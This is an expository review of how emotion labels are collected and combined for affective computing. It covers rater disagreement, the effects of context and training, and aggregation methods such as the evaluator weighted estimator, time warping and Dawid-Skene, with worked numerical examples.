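Observers depend heavily on context. In an experiment by Aviezer and colleagues, most people labelled the same standard expression of disgust as disgust in one setting and anger in another. *When Human Coders (and Machines) Disagree on the Meaning of Facial Affect* (Hoque, el Kaliouby and Picard, 2009) cites this result and reports a similar ambiguity in the tutoring videos, where raised lip corners were among the most informative facial movements for both delight and frustration.

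They also tested how well people label short clips. They cut 8-second clips from ten of the tutoring sessions, each around a moment on which the two trained judges had agreed, and showed the clips in random order to three new coders. Kappas ranged from 0.25 to 0.38 between the new coders and the judges' labels, and from 0.31 to 0.46 among the new coders. The coders did well on delight, with agreement above 80%, and worst on confusion and frustration.

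The trained judges' kappa of 0.71 covers only the moments they chose to mark, according to Graesser and colleagues. Across all moments it was 0.36, and between the students and their peers it was 0.08, which is slightly above chance. Hoque and colleagues exaggerate both ends when they describe this as a fall from high agreement to below chance.

The claim about chance rests on Hoque and colleagues' estimate that chance agreement was 51%, which they calculated from how often each label occurred. They compared both the percentages of agreement and the kappas with that figure. But kappa already corrects for chance, and the new coders' kappas were all well above zero, so these coders agreed more often than expected by chance. The percentages and kappas together imply that chance agreement was only about 15% to 19%.

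Seeing the whole session probably helps, but this experiment cannot show by how much. The clips came only from moments on which the judges had agreed perfectly, so almost any new coder would have agreed less. The new coders may also have differed from the judges in skill. In a fairer test, the same coders would label randomly chosen moments, some with the surrounding video and some without it.

A rater can also disagree with themselves when the sound or picture is missing. For *Unimodalities Count as Perspectives in Multimodal Emotion Annotation* (2023), Du, Labat and colleagues collected 94 ten-second clips, approximately, from YouTube reviews. Three students rated every clip as text, as sound, as silent video and with all three together, in shuffled order. A student gave all four versions of a clip the same valence on a five-point scale in only about a quarter of cases. One student labelled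 the text of a clip as enthrallment, the sound as contentment, the silent video as disappointment and the full clip as irritation.

The students agreed most on the text. Krippendorff's alpha, treating valence as a numerical scale, was 0.75 for text, 0.55 for sound, 0.50 for silent video and 0.53 for the full clip. But Truong and colleagues found that observers of gamers usually agreed better when they had more than one channel. The difference may come from the recordings, since reviewers often state their opinion in words and gamers may not. Channels can also conflict. If someone praises a product with a sour face, one rater may trust the words and another the face.

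### What training changes

The students in the review study then spent four hours labelling 64 of the clips together and discussing their differences, before rating the other 30 again on their own. Their kappa rose from 0.11 to 0.34 for silent video but only from 0.31 to 0.32 for the full clips. These results depend on how the statistic treats near misses. With alpha weighted by the distance between scores, agreement rose from 0.54 to 0.71 for the full clips and fell from 0.70 to 0.57 for sound. The study had 30 clips, three raters and no untrained comparison group, so it gives only a rough idea of what training does.

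Du and colleagues point out that training also reduces the variety of views. The raters may become better at recognising emotion, or they may simply settle on the same habits. *Knowing Your Annotator* (2023), which covers 20 people rating engagement in gameplay videos, found that trained annotators were more reliable than the best untrained crowdworkers. That result concerns consistency, which could come from either better recognition or shared habits.

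The tutoring study offers a partial check because it includes the learners' own labels. Across all moments, the two trained judges agreed with the learners better (kappas of 0.14 and 0.16) than the untrained peers did (0.08), but they agreed far better with each other (0.36). Their training in facial movements and tutoring may therefore have done more to make their labels consistent than to help them recognise what the learners felt. Each learner was rated by only one peer, so the study could not measure how well untrained peers agree with each other.

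### Overlapping emotions and different boundaries

Raters can still disagree when they share a background and know the full context. Öhman, Koufakou and Diegoli (2026) looked for patterns in such disagreements in *The Structure of Disagreement in Emotion Annotation*. They began with 1,677 roughly sentence-length passages from Hemingway's *The Old Man and the Sea*. Three research assistants, all women in their mid-twenties from the same research group, read the whole book and then labelled the passages in order. They could assign each passage up to three of eight emotions or mark it as having none.

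Agreement was poor by the usual measure, with alphas from 0.09 for trust to 0.28 for sadness. The two assistants who labelled most of the book put the same emotion first for 42% of passages. But they had at least one emotion in common for 62%, so they partly agreed on some passages where their first choices differed.

The remaining differences also followed a pattern. Öhman and colleagues measured them with "lift", which is how often two labels occur together divided by how often they would by chance, so a value of 1 means no association. When the first assistant chose anger, the other chose disgust 2.41 times as often as usual. Each assistant also tended to choose anger and disgust together, which suggests that the two emotions overlap, at least in this book.

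When the first assistant chose fear, the other chose anticipation 1.52 times as often as usual, but neither often gave both labels to the same passage. They seem to have treated the labels as alternative descriptions of a character expecting danger. For one passage, the first assistant chose anticipation and fear, while the other left the first label blank and typed "pessimism". They may have understood the passage in much the same way but described it in different words.

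The assistants also differed in which emotions they combined. One never combined anger with joy, while the other did so more often than chance would predict. Öhman and colleagues could not tell from the novel alone whether the second assistant had different ideas about anger and joy or used more labels in general.

GoEmotions is a collection of Reddit comments with 211,225 individual annotations from 82 raters, who chose from 27 emotions and "neutral". One analysis compared the number of labels that 76 of these raters gave with the number that others gave to the same comments. Half of the 76 differed from their co-raters' average by no more than about 0.12 labels per comment. One rater averaged almost two extra labels per comment, and the next highest averaged about 0.7 extra.

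Even after allowing for this general tendency, Öhman and colleagues found that raters drew boundaries between similar emotions differently. They examined six pairs, including anger and annoyance, and joy and excitement. The same rater could combine one pair unusually often and keep another unusually separate. A rater's habits with one pair are therefore a poor guide to their habits with another.

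Blank answers can look like disagreement too. The third assistant gave an emotion for only 184 of the 1,677 passages from the novel. If a blank counts as "no emotion", her labels have an average F1 score of only 0.08 with each of the other two. On the 184 passages she did label, the scores were 0.39 and 0.38. Only part of this rise comes from excluding blanks. She also seems to have labelled passages that were easier to agree on, because the other two assistants scored 0.49 with each other on these passages, compared with 0.38 on the whole book. GoEmotions raters could instead mark a comment as "very unclear", which, like a blank, doesn't mean that the rater found no emotion. Some raters did so for more than a tenth of their comments, while others never did.

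The third dataset, the English part of BRIGHTER, contains 5,655 short texts. Between 5 and 30 people rated each text from 0 to 3 on six emotions. Öhman and colleagues used these ratings to separate two kinds of disagreement that a single score combines: whether an emotion is present and how strong it is. They measured disagreement about presence with entropy, which is zero when everyone agrees and highest when raters split evenly. Entropy ranged from 0.22 for anger to 0.46 for fear and anxiety.

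Among people who had seen the emotion, the average gap between two people's ratings of its strength ranged from 0.17 of the largest possible gap for happiness to 0.22 for sadness. Raters disagreed much more about whether fear was present than about whether anger was, but they disagreed about strength to a similar degree for all six emotions. Disagreement about the presence of anger may be low partly because of how often anger occurs, since raters easily agree about an emotion that is plainly absent from most texts.

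When people disagree about whether an emotion is present, they may often be disagreeing about whether a faint emotion counts. Troiano, Padó and Klinger (2021), in *Emotion Ratings*, asked three students to mark 700 sentences as emotional or neutral from their own point of view as readers. The students also rated the strength of the emotion in sentences they marked as emotional, and their confidence for every sentence. All three agreed on 392 sentences. When two students disagreed, the one who saw emotion usually rated it as weak and was not very confident. In one set of 11 disagreements, that student chose the lowest strength 10 times and never chose the highest confidence.

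Researchers could raise agreement by counting only strong emotions, but they would lose most of the emotional sentences. When Troiano and colleagues treated everything below the highest strength as neutral, the number of sentences with unanimous agreement rose from 392 to 626, but the number of those that were emotional fell from 304 to 7.

Öhman and colleagues did not experimentally vary the task, and they present these patterns as clues to why raters disagree, not as proof. For example, choosing anger first might bring disgust to mind as a second label. To test this, researchers would have to vary the order in which people see the labels.

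They would also need to keep each person's answers, because different disagreements can produce the same vote totals. Suppose three annotators give fear two votes and anticipation one. One annotator may have chosen both emotions, another only fear, and the third neither. Alternatively, two may have chosen only fear and the third only anticipation. Anticipation accompanies fear in the first case but replaces it in the second.

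### Telling the causes apart

Most disagreements about the same moment come from random error, shared error, raters using the scale differently, or raters answering different questions. Several of these causes can affect the same rating, and a single agreement score cannot separate them.

Random error includes slips of the joystick, lapses of attention and guesses about ambiguous clips. Researchers can estimate it by having the same person rate the same material twice under the same conditions, far enough apart to forget their first answers. Differences without any pattern point to random error. The game players' two reviews don't provide a clean estimate because the method changed between them. With self-reports, a longer wait also lets the memory of the feeling fade along with the memory of the first answer.

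When people use the scale differently, their ratings differ in a consistent way, such as one person always giving higher numbers or using a wider range. In Busso and Narayanan's study, actors chose the lowest or highest valence score for 20.4% of their own turns, compared with 12.5% for outside raters. The actors may have used the scale more freely or experienced the scenes as more intense. Asking the actors and outside raters to rate the same clips of other people could help decide between these explanations. An actor who also gave extreme scores to those clips would probably be using the scale differently.

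Researchers can also ask raters for comparisons instead of scores, such as whether arousal has gone up or down. Yannakakis and Martínez (2015), in *Grounding truth via ordinal annotation*, found that raters agreed with each other significantly more when they used a tool based on ranks than when they used one based on ratings. One would expect this if people differ in how they use numbers. But ranking also removes real differences in level, so it cannot show whether someone was cheerful or miserable throughout a recording.

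Shared error is harder to detect because the raters agree with one another and would give the same answers again. *Dynamic Facial Expression of Emotion and Observer Inference* describes an experiment by Hess and Kleck in which judges had to decide whether facial expressions were spontaneous or deliberate. The judges reported relying on wrinkles around the eyes, but these did not distinguish the two conditions. The researchers could discover this because they knew which expressions were spontaneous, but there is no such direct way to check what a person felt.

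Raters who answer different questions, such as how someone looked and how that person felt, can disagree without anyone making a mistake. Öhman and colleagues note that an emotion in a text may belong to a character or to the reader, and that instructions rarely specify which to label.

Researchers can test whether a disagreement comes from the wording of the task by asking the same observers how a person looks and, separately, how she probably feels. Suppose a debater reports terror but a panel labels her as calm. If the panel then answers that she looks calm but probably feels terrified, the original disagreement came from the wording. If it answers "calm" to both questions, either the observers missed the feeling or her report is wrong, and their answers alone cannot show which.

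## How are many ratings turned into one label?

Researchers usually make a single label in four steps: they clean the ratings, correct for annotators' reaction time, decide whose ratings to keep, and combine what remains. Stappen, Schumann and colleagues (2021), who developed the *MuSe-Toolbox* software to compare ways of combining continuous traces, write that no method has become standard. Two teams can therefore produce different "gold standard" labels from the same ratings.

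### Cleaning the ratings

Some raters don't pay attention. *Modeling emotion in complex stories* (Ong, Wu and colleagues, 2019) presents the Stanford Emotional Narratives Dataset, for which 49 people told emotional stories from their own lives on camera. Its 193 clips average 2 minutes 15 seconds. Each of 700 online observers watched eight clips and moved a slider to show how they thought the storyteller felt while speaking.

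Ong and colleagues asked observers two true-or-false questions about each clip and discarded an observer's trace if either answer was wrong. They also discarded traces in which the slider never moved. They kept 3,955 of the 5,600 traces, about 20 per clip. The slider rule probably excluded idle observers, but it would also exclude someone who thought the storyteller's mood stayed the same.

Researchers then often smooth the traces to remove small slips of the hand. A moving average replaces each reading with the mean of the readings around it. A Savitzky-Golay filter fits a simple curve to each short stretch of the trace, which preserves peaks better. When Stappen and colleagues applied both to stretches of 4.25 seconds, the moving average flattened the trace so much that information was lost. Both filters smooth a brief flash of anger in the same way as a slip of the hand, so they can also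 remove real changes in emotion.

Many researchers also standardise the ratings by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation. Standardising all of one annotator's ratings together corrects for a habit of giving high numbers or using a narrow range. Standardising each recording separately also removes real differences between recordings, so a cheerful recording and a miserable one both average zero.

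Stappen and colleagues tested how standardising each recording affects models that predict arousal in YouTube car reviews. It lowered the concordance correlation coefficient (CCC) between predictions and labels from 0.36 to 0.27 with one way of combining the traces, and raised it from 0.28 to 0.38 with another. Each model was tested on its own version of the labels, so these scores can't show which labels are more accurate. A higher score may only mean that the labels were easier to predict, and Stappen and colleagues caution that the numbers alone have limited value.

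In *Weak Ground Truth Determination of Continuous Human-Rated Data*, Kosir, Strle and Meza (2021) transform the ratings to reduce each rater's bias and maximise agreement before combining them. This step produces some of the agreement, so the final agreement is weak evidence that the raters perceived the same emotion.

Another option is to discard the recordings that raters disagree about. In *Combining Categorical and Primitives-Based Emotion Recognition*, Grimm, Mower and colleagues (2006) had 18 listeners rate 680 acted sentences on five-step scales and kept only the 614 for which the ratings deviated by no more than one step. The average spread of the valence ratings hardly changed, falling from 0.35 to 0.34 on a scale from −1 to 1. But this removed the 66 most contested sentences, which were probably among the hardest, from the tests of their model.

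### Correcting reaction lag

The simplest way to correct for reaction time is to shift every trace back by the same few seconds. According to Stappen and colleagues, researchers have chosen the shift by trying several and measuring the resulting performance. But a fixed shift cannot adjust to a delay that changes during a session.

Dynamic time warping (DTW) stretches and compresses the traces instead. Suppose one observer's readings over five seconds are 1, 1, 4, 4, 4 and another's are 1, 1, 1, 4, 4. They differ by three points in the third second. DTW can match one reading with several in the other trace, as long as it keeps the readings in order and matches the two starts and the two ends. Of these matchings, it uses the one with the smallest total difference. Here it matches the first observer's two 1s with the second's three, and the first's three 4s with the second's two, so the difference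 disappears.

This is the right correction if the second observer was slow to move the joystick, but if they took longer to notice that the person had cheered up, DTW removes a real disagreement. The danger is greater when one trace is a self-report. Ong and colleagues point out that storytellers know how a story will end before they begin it, so their ratings may turn negative well before any observer's.

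For the SEWA recordings of people discussing adverts, Kossaifi and colleagues used canonical time warping, which combines DTW with canonical correlation analysis. Canonical correlation analysis finds weighted combinations of two sets of measurements that correlate as strongly as possible. They searched for versions of the annotators' traces that correlated highly with one another and with measurements of the sound and picture. *Generating Labels for Regression of Subjective Constructs using Triplet Embeddings* (2019) describes other methods that adjust the label's values to fit such measurements better, though its own method builds labels from comparisons between moments instead of scores.

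Using the audio and video in this way makes later tests too easy, because the label gives more weight to the parts of the annotators' judgement that audio and video measurements can predict. A model that relies on similar measurements will then score better than it would against the annotators' ratings alone.

### Deciding whose ratings count

Jeong, Liao and colleagues (2026) describe a typical decision about an unusual annotator in *DementiaBank-Emotion*. The dataset has 1,492 utterances from 54 people with Alzheimer's disease and 54 healthy controls, all describing a drawing of children stealing cookies while a sink overflows. Annotators labelled each utterance with one of six emotions or "neutral".

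Four annotators labelled the healthy group, and the share of utterances they marked as emotional ranged from 5% to 26%. Two of the four were new to the project. Jeong and colleagues excluded one of these two after comparing agreement between each pair of annotators. They kept the other because they needed at least three annotators. The remaining three had a Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters, of only 0.254.

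L3's labels were unusual but not necessarily wrong. The annotators also worked in different ways. The two experienced annotators listened for changes from a speaker's usual voice, while one of the newcomers estimated that they relied 90% on the written guidelines and 10% on perception.

Jeong and colleagues then chose each utterance's label by vote. If neutral tied with an emotion, they chose the emotion. They settled other ties by the annotators' confidence, and marked the utterance as ambiguous if that failed. The patients had five annotators, so two votes for neutral, two for joy and one for sadness would produce the label "joy". Three annotators who all vote cannot produce a two-way tie, so the tie rule could add emotional labels mainly to the patients' speech. Jeong and colleagues report that 16.9% of the patients' labelled utterances were emotional, compared with 5.7% of the controls',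 and the rule may account for some of this difference.

The vote also discarded some emotional speech. When one patient said "she don't know what the hell to think of it", two annotators chose disgust, two chose anger and one chose sadness. All five heard an unpleasant emotion, but the utterance was labeled ambiguous and left out of the counts of emotional speech. The same happened to 145 others, and 137 of the 146 came from patients.

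Ong and colleagues made a more consequential exclusion when they left the storytellers' self-reports out of their gold standard and used only the observers' ratings. The storytellers had watched their own recordings and rated how they felt while speaking, with a reading every half second. Ong and colleagues published these self-reports, but they argue that storytellers have information a computer lacks, such as bodily sensations and knowledge of the ending, and that perceived emotion is arguably the right goal for a computer.

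That is a good reason to test a computer on perceived emotion, but it doesn't justify treating the result as felt emotion. Ong and colleagues recognise the difference later in the paper, where they write that videos collected from the internet often lack a "ground truth" because the people in them did not report their feelings.

In *Emotion Estimation in Speech Using a 3D Emotion Space Concept*, Grimm and Kroschel (2007) used listeners' ratings of guests on a German talk show because the guests' own ratings were not available. For this study, they defined emotion as only the part of a person's inner state that a listener can observe. K-EmoCon includes self-reports, but its majority vote covers only the five outside raters, so a model trained on that vote learns to predict perceived emotion.

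### Means, medians and votes

Suppose three people rate the valence of four moments on a five-point scale. A gives 1, 2, 3 and 4, B gives 1, 2, 4 and 5, and C gives 4, 3, 2 and 2. A and B think the person on screen is cheering up, while C thinks the person's mood is getting worse.

The means of their ratings are 2, 2.3, 3 and 3.7. Taking the mean makes sense if all three raters are judging the same thing, are about equally accurate, and make errors that tend to cancel. Averaging n ratings divides the error variance by n if the errors are independent and have equal variance, but it does not remove errors that the raters share.

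The median is the middle rating, which here is 1, 2, 3 and 4 at the four moments. It suits a panel in which a few people sometimes give extreme answers, because it depends on how many ratings are above or below a value, not on how far away they are. If C had answered 5 instead of 4 at the first moment, the mean would have risen but the median would still be 1.

A majority vote picks the answer that more than half of the raters gave, while a plurality vote picks the most common answer, even if most raters chose something else. At the first two moments, A and B agree, so their answer wins under either rule. At the last two, all three answers differ and none wins. Votes work better for categories than for scales because they ignore how close two ratings are, so 4 and 5 count as no closer than 1 and 5. Voting also relies on raters being more likely to give the right answer than any particular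 wrong one.

### Weighting raters by agreement

The evaluator weighted estimator (EWE) is a mean that gives more weight to raters who agree with the group. Stappen and colleagues trace it to a 2005 paper by Grimm and Kroschel, who used its weights for the talk-show recordings. In Ong and colleagues' version, a rater's weight w is the correlation between that rater's trace and the plain mean of all the traces, and the label at each moment is:

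EWE = (w₁ × rating₁ + w₂ × rating₂ + …) / (w₁ + w₂ + …)

The rule assumes that raters who agree with the group are more accurate. This is plausible if everyone is judging the same thing and some raters are careless, but it does not follow if one rater has better information than the rest.

In the example, the correlations with the plain mean are about 0.99 for A, 0.99 for B and −0.90 for C. The result depends on how the researcher handles C's negative weight.

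| Moment | A | B | C | Mean | Median | EWE, negative weight kept | EWE, negative weight set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 2.0 | 1 | −1.5 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2.3 | 2 | 1.2 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 3.0 | 3 | 4.8 | 3.5 |
| 4 | 4 | 5 | 2 | 3.7 | 4 | 6.6 | 4.5 |

Keeping the negative weight reverses the effect of C's ratings, so C's drop from 4 to 2 pushes the label up. The first and last labels also fall outside the five-point scale. Setting the weight to zero gives sensible numbers but removes C's ratings from the label.

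That may be harmless if C is an inattentive observer. But if C is the person on screen, rating their own feelings, the label rises from 1 to 4.5 while that person reports feeling worse and worse. Unlike the plain mean, this version of the EWE contains no trace of the self-report, and its formula doesn't account for C having evidence the others lack.

The papers and software differ in how they handle negative weights. Ong and colleagues' printed formula sets no lower limit on the weights. Stappen and colleagues write that negatively correlated traces "can be completely disregarded". The documentation for *evaluator_weighted_estimator()*, a function in a software package from the speech-analysis company audEERING, defines the weights but gives no rule for negative ones. Anyone using the EWE therefore needs to check the code and report how many raters had negative weights.

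Each rater is also compared with a plain mean that includes their own trace, which inflates the weights in small panels. B's correlation is 0.99 with the plain mean, but only 0.73 with the mean of A and C. Another function in the same package, audEERING's *rater_agreement()*, avoids this by comparing each rater with the mean of the others. The effect matters less in a large panel. In *The Vera am Mittag German Audio-Visual Emotional Speech Database* (Grimm, Kroschel and Narayanan, 2008), 17 listeners rated the first 499 talk-show utterances, but only six rated the other 519, because the other listeners were no longer available. Each listener made up about 6% of the plain mean in the first part and 17% in the second.

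Stappen and colleagues compare each rater with the others and also replace the ordinary correlation with the CCC. In the example, the weights become 0.56 for A, 0.19 for B and −0.85 for C. They add up to about −0.10, and dividing by this sum would give a label of about 25 at the first moment and −14 at the last. A researcher therefore has to deal with C's negative weight before calculating the label.

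With many observers, the EWE is less fragile, but it still measures only the panel's opinion. Ong and colleagues compared each observer with the EWE of all the others and found an average CCC of 0.50 on the test clips. Their best model reached 0.42, which was not significantly different, so it came close to matching a typical observer's agreement with the rest of the panel. Testing whether it also matched an observer's accuracy about the storyteller's emotions would require comparing both with the self-reports.

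### Aligning and weighting together

Stappen and colleagues' method, rater-aligned annotation weighting (RAAW), first aligns the traces in time using a fast form of canonical time warping that can handle many traces at once. It then computes each rater's CCC with the others, can drop raters whose agreement is negative, and averages the remaining traces, using the CCCs as weights. The method assumes that differences in timing are delays and that agreement indicates accuracy.

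In their paper, Stappen and colleagues compute the weights from the aligned traces, but the instructions they published with the code refer to agreement between the raw traces. A perceptive but slow annotator would get a higher weight from the aligned traces than from the raw ones.

In tests on car reviews, RAAW, the EWE and canonical time warping produced valence labels that models could predict about equally well, with CCCs of 0.55 to 0.56. A fourth method, DTW barycentre averaging, which looks for the trace with the smallest total squared warping distance from all the raters' traces, scored only 0.42. For arousal, canonical time warping scored highest, at 0.35, and the EWE lowest, at 0.25. Each model was predicting a different set of labels.

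RAAW can combine any signals that change over time, not only ratings. In *A Physiologically-Adapted Gold Standard for Arousal during Stress*, Baird, Schumann and colleagues (2021) used it to combine observers' ratings with physiological measurements. Three annotators had rated the arousal of 53 German speakers recorded in a mock job interview designed to cause stress, but the average correlation between annotators was only 0.173. Baird and colleagues reasoned that people may hide their arousal from an interviewer while their bodies still show it.

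When skin conductance, which rises as people sweat, replaced the annotator who agreed least with the others, the average correlation among the three signals increased to 0.230. Removing that annotator would probably have raised the average anyway, so the increase does not show that skin conductance tracks what the annotators saw. The average correlation fell to 0.158 when heart rate replaced the annotator instead, and to 0.108 when breathing did.

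Baird and colleagues then trained models to predict each version of the label from the speakers' voices, faces and words. Across the combinations of inputs they tried, the average CCC was 0.38 for the three annotators' label and 0.40 for the version with skin conductance. It was highest, at 0.53, for a label made only from skin conductance, heart rate and breathing.

A label can score higher without being a better measure of perceived arousal, since leaving out the annotators' ratings can raise the score. Baird and colleagues suspect that the bodily signals helped partly by making the label smoother, and a smoother trace is often easier to predict. They also point out that their best result, 0.62, came from a label that combined all three annotators' ratings with skin conductance and heart rate. But this fused label no longer has a clear meaning, because it mixes judgements of how aroused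 the speaker looked with bodily measurements and includes nothing the speaker reported.

### Estimating a hidden truth

Another approach treats the true label as unknown and estimates it together with each rater's errors. Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published the classic version for categorical labels in 1979, and their example was doctors assessing the same patients. Each rater has a table of error rates, such as how often they answer "neutral" when the true answer is "sad".

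The method starts with a rough guess at the true labels, such as the majority vote. It uses the guess to estimate each rater's error rates, then uses those rates to estimate how probable each label is for each recording. It repeats these two steps until the estimates stop changing.

Suppose 10% of clips are truly sad and the rest are neutral. Two raters each answer "neutral" for 60% of sad clips and 95% of neutral ones. A third answers "sad" for 80% of sad clips and 2% of neutral ones. If the first two answer "neutral" and the third answers "sad", the probability of these answers is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.8, or 0.288, for a sad clip and 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.02, or about 0.018, for a neutral one. Weighting these by the shares of sad and neutral clips gives a 64% probability that the clip is sad, although a majority vote would label it "neutral".

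The model can therefore produce a label that differs from the majority's, which neither kind of vote can do. But it makes the strong assumptions that each clip has exactly one true category, that each rater's error rates stay the same from clip to clip, and that raters make their errors independently. It is also fitted without true labels, so if several observers make the same mistake about people who hide their feelings, it will usually estimate low error rates for the observers and high ones for the self-reports.

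For continuous traces, the corresponding idea is that everyone gives a distorted copy of one hidden signal. *Joint Multi-Dimensional Model for Global and Time-Series Annotations* (2020) cites earlier work that describes traces as "noisy distortions of the ground truth". In a simple version, a rater's trace at time t is:

rating(t) = a × hidden signal(t − d) + b + noise

Here d is the rater's delay, b is the rater's tendency to rate high or low, and a is how widely the rater uses the scale. The model estimates these numbers for every rater, along with the hidden signal. It corrects for delay, personal habits and random error in one step, while the other methods correct for them separately.

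The ratings alone can't determine the scale or direction of the hidden signal, so researchers have to choose both in advance. Doubling the signal and halving every rater's a, for instance, would produce the same traces. In the example of A, B and C, the model could fit C's ratings with a negative a. It would then treat C as a fairly precise rater who uses the scale in reverse, when C may be rating something else. The model would need a second hidden signal to represent that possibility.

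A neural network can also learn to combine the traces. Shoer and Erzin (2025), in *Learning Annotation Consensus for Continuous Emotion Recognition*, trained two networks together. One combines the annotators' traces into a consensus, and the other learns to predict that consensus from speech. On RECOLA, a set of recordings of French speakers working together remotely, this method raised the CCC from 0.39 to 0.44 for valence and from 0.65 to 0.67 for arousal, compared with training on the usual gold standard.

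Shoer and Erzin present this as an alternative to relying on a single reference label, but half of their training objective measures how closely the consensus matches one. The annotators' separate traces may help the network learn, but Shoer and Erzin still score its predictions against that gold-standard label.

Their second dataset, COGNIMUSE, contains half-hour excerpts from seven films. The consensus network's input traces recorded the emotions viewers felt, while the reference label recorded the emotions the films were meant to convey, so the network was learning to predict intended emotion from felt emotion. An accurate report of boredom during a scene meant to be frightening would therefore count as an error.

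## What does averaging remove, and what does it leave in?

In an invented example, a person and five observers rate how pleasant the person's feelings are at two moments of a conversation, on a scale from 1 to 5. The person's own rating comes first in each row:

- First moment: 1, 4, 4, 5, 4, 4
- Second moment: 4, 4, 3, 4, 4, 3

Both rows have a mean of 3.67, a median of 4 and a majority vote of 4, so each of these rules gives the two moments the same label. But at the first moment the person reported feeling terrible while the observers' average was 4.2, and at the second the person's rating and the observers' average were only 0.4 points apart.

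Publishing the standard deviation alongside the mean would distinguish the two moments, since it is 1.25 for the first and 0.47 for the second. But it would not show that the person answered 1, because the standard deviation would be the same if an observer had answered 1 and the person 4. Öhman and colleagues describe a similar loss when researchers keep only the vote totals for emotion categories.

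### The statistical case for averaging

Researchers have a good reason to average. Suppose each observer's rating is the sum of the true value, an error c that all observers share, and an individual error. The individual errors are independent, with mean zero and variance s².

Averaging k ratings leaves c unchanged, because every rating contains it. The individual errors partly cancel. The sum of k of them has variance ks², and dividing the sum by k divides its variance by k², which leaves s²/k. The expected squared error of the mean is therefore:

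c² + s²/k

If c is 0.5 and s is 1, one observer has an expected squared error of 1.25, the mean of five has 0.45, and the mean of twenty has 0.30. Adding more observers cannot bring the error below 0.25.

*Decision System Engineering* (Arbuzov, 2026), a general model of panels such as hiring committees and peer reviewers, separates chance errors from the lasting biases that each judge brings to every case. Averaging can cancel some of these biases, as when one observer tends to rate high and another low. But if the same five people label a whole dataset, any bias left after averaging recurs in every label, and labelling more clips does not remove it.

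According to *The Wisdom of Small Crowds* (2012), the mean of a panel's forecasts is better than the forecast of its average member except in rare circumstances. When raters are scored by squared error, their mean never has a larger error than they do on average, because their average squared error equals the squared error of their mean plus the variance of their ratings.

How much averaging helps depends on what the label is for. At the first moment, the five observers' ratings (4, 4, 5, 4 and 4) have a variance of 0.16. If the researcher wants to recover the person's own report of 1, the individual ratings have an average squared error of 10.4, and their mean has a squared error of 10.24. If the researcher wants to know how the person looked, and the right answer is 4, these errors are 0.2 for the individual ratings and 0.04 for their mean. Averaging removes 0.16 in both cases, which is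 four fifths of the error about how the person looked but less than 2% of the error about what the person reported.

Mower, Matarić and Narayanan, in *Evaluating Evaluators*, tested averaging on the speech of the five actresses in IEMOCAP. They trained models to predict, from the sound, each of two evaluators' ratings or their average. For activation, models trained on the average were right 56.9% of the time, compared with 47.8% and 55.8% for models trained on each evaluator. For valence, the figures were 52.7%, 52.2% and 44.3%. Only the two larger gaps, 9.1 points for activation and 8.4 for valence, were statistically significant. Models trained on the average also predicted each evaluator's own ratings about as well as models trained on that evaluator alone, so averaging did no detectable harm. This is modest support for averaging, since there were only two evaluators. The results also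 concern how well sound predicts observers' ratings, not what the actresses felt.

### Errors that observers share

Most errors are neither fully shared nor fully independent. If each observer's error has variance σ² and any two observers' errors have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the average error is:

σ² × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/k]

The second term in the brackets shrinks as the panel grows, but the first does not. A panel of k such observers is worth only this many independent ones:

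k / [1 + (k − 1)ρ]

Clemen and Winkler (1985) showed in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* that a set of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones. In an example by Arbuzov, twelve judges with similar training have biases that correlate at 0.9, so averaging their ratings removes bias about as well as averaging 1.1 independent judges would. Averaging still shrinks their independent chance errors to 0.29 of a single judge's. The panel's average is therefore much steadier than one judge's rating, but almost as biased.

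Judges often share errors because they share evidence. Broomell and Budescu (2009), in *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, built a mathematical model of agreement between judges who rely on the same cues. Judges agree more when the cues are correlated and when the judges weight them similarly. The paper describes an experiment at *Time* magazine in which thirteen managers and salespeople used the same five pieces of information to forecast how many pages the magazine would sell in a year. Their forecasts had an average correlation of 0.60. If their errors correlated as strongly, the thirteen forecasts were equivalent to about 1.6 independent ones.

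Similarly, observers of emotion usually all see the same clip or read the same message, so a helpdesk customer's polite "thank you" may mislead every annotator in the same way.

Some shared errors are easy to correct. If observers always rate half a point too high, a researcher who knows this can subtract half a point, and the error does not affect correlations. But if observers are right when people show their feelings and wrong when people hide them, no single correction works. The error then changes from moment to moment and lowers the correlation with what people felt.

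Majority votes also cancel independent mistakes, but when most observers are likely to make the same mistake, adding observers can make the wrong label almost certain. Suppose there are two possible answers and each observer independently has a 60% chance of choosing the right one. A majority of five is right 68% of the time, and a majority of twenty-five 85% of the time. Now suppose a polite smile misleads people, so that each has a 40% chance of being right. A majority of five is then right 32% of the time, and a majority of twenty-five 15% of the time.

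Votes on emotion settle quickly. Burmania and Busso (2017), in *A Stepwise Analysis of Aggregated Crowdsourced Labels Describing Multimodal Emotional Behaviors*, took 599 videos of improvised scenes and recalculated the winning emotion as each new online rating arrived. After the sixth rater, each extra rating changed fewer than 10% of the labels. Going from 3 raters to 20 changed 24% of the labels, and many of these changes came from later ratings breaking ties. A stable label can still be wrong, for example if a smile misleads most of the raters.

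### How close can a panel come to the self-report?

The error formulas require a true value, which nobody has for felt emotion. A related formula requires only two correlations that researchers can measure: r_so, between the self-report and a single observer's ratings, and r_oo, between two observers' ratings.

The formula assumes that observers are exchangeable, meaning that each has the same correlation with the self-report and every pair has the same correlation with each other. It also assumes that everyone's ratings are standardised to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The derivation has three steps:

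1. The covariance between the self-report and the panel's mean is the average of k covariances that each equal r_so, so it is also r_so.
2. The sum of the observers' ratings has a variance of k + k(k − 1)r_oo, because it contains k variances of 1 and k(k − 1) covariances of r_oo. Dividing by k² gives the variance of the mean, [1 + (k − 1)r_oo]/k.
3. A correlation is the covariance divided by both standard deviations, and the self-report's is 1.

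The result is:

self-panel correlation = r_so × √k / √[1 + (k − 1)r_oo]

As the panel grows, the variance of its mean approaches r_oo, so the mean's correlation with the self-report approaches r_so/√r_oo. If the self-report and the observers' ratings are positively correlated, adding observers always raises this correlation, but never above that limit.

Broomell and Budescu trace the formula to a 1978 paper by Hogarth on how many experts to consult. Tsujimoto, Hamilton and Berger (1990), in *Averaging Multiple Judges to Improve Validity*, found that a simple equation predicted the validity of averaged judgments very accurately for panels of any size. Averaging could help a great deal when the judges overlapped little.

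A second formula, named after Spearman and Brown, gives the reliability of the panel's mean:

panel reliability = k × r_oo / [1 + (k − 1)r_oo]

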